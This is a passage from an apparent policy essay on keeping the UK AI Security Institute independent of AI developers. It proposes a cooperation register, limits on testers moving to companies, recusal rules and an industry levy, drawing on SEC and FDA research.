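None of this requires a new law, and it would take little staff time. Companies would object to entries that reveal unreleased products, so those entries would have to wait until release. AISI might worry that a company would refuse to cooperate at all rather than be listed as a partial cooperator. Including every major developer in the register would address much of this worry, because a company that refused would be listed too. Some details, such as which safeguards AISI defeated and how, should stay secret.

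### Limits on job moves

Britain already requires ministers and senior officials to seek advice or permission before taking certain outside jobs within two years of leaving office. To limit companies' influence through staff moves and status, a stricter rule for AI could stop testers from moving straight to a company whose model they had just examined. It could also bar people from testing a former employer's models for a year or two.

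The evidence that job moves corrupt judgement is mixed. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the commission had, on average, won tougher results while at the commission, though there were some signs of the opposite among those based in Washington. The lawyers who won tougher results may have been showing future employers how good they were. A tester who finds a serious flaw in a model might impress an AI developer in the same way.

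A waiting period would cost the government little money. If 15 testers left for AI companies each year and the state paid each of them for a six-month wait, at an annual salary of £100,000, the bill would be £750,000, a little over 1% of AISI's budget of roughly £60 million. Recruitment is the larger worry. People accept lower pay at AISI partly because the experience is valuable elsewhere, and some would not come if they had to wait to use it. The business committee itself wants to protect the institute's access to talent.

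Recusal rules, which keep people away from decisions that involve their own interests, are less burdensome than a ban and deal with most cases, but they have limits at the top of an organisation. In her letter about Matt Clifford's role at Anthropic and his post as chair of ARIA, which the House of Commons published, Onwurah asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict "too significant to be managed through recusal". ARIA funds so much AI research that a chair who leaves the room for every decision about AI cannot do much of the job. For such posts, a flat rule against holding both jobs would be simpler and would affect few people.

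### A levy on the companies

Companies already give money to AISI's grant programme, but they choose how much to give and when to stop. Under a levy, a developer would owe its share whatever AISI wrote about its models, and AISI would depend less on the yearly decisions of ministers who want to attract the industry. Britain funds other regulators this way. Banks and insurers pay for the Financial Conduct Authority, and Ofcom charges large platforms for the cost of enforcing the Online Safety Act.

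Suppose a levy raised AISI's whole £60 million from the frontier developers, in proportion to their British sales. A company with 40% of those sales would pay £24 million a year, more than four times what OpenAI gave to the grant programme. That sum would be minor for a large developer, but AISI would lose 40% of its income if the company left Britain, which would give it a reason to keep the company happy. Parliament could avoid this by making the Treasury cover any shortfall. It should also exempt small firms, or the levy would protect the largest developers from new rivals, as Stigler would have predicted.

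Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration fees to review new medicines, and in return the agency has committed to deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that medicines approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than those approved at other times. AI companies that pay for tests will also want them done quickly. A levy law should therefore let Parliament set the budget and leave AISI to decide how long a test takes.

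The companies would object to paying, and the Treasury generally dislikes reserving a tax for one body. The US government would be harder to win over, since nearly all the paying companies would be American and it has already threatened tariffs over Britain's Digital Services Tax. A charge that only recovers the cost of testing would be easier to defend than a tax on revenue. Ministers who still thought a charge too provocative could fund AISI from general taxation under a multi-year settlement, which would partly protect it from annual bargaining without charging the developers.
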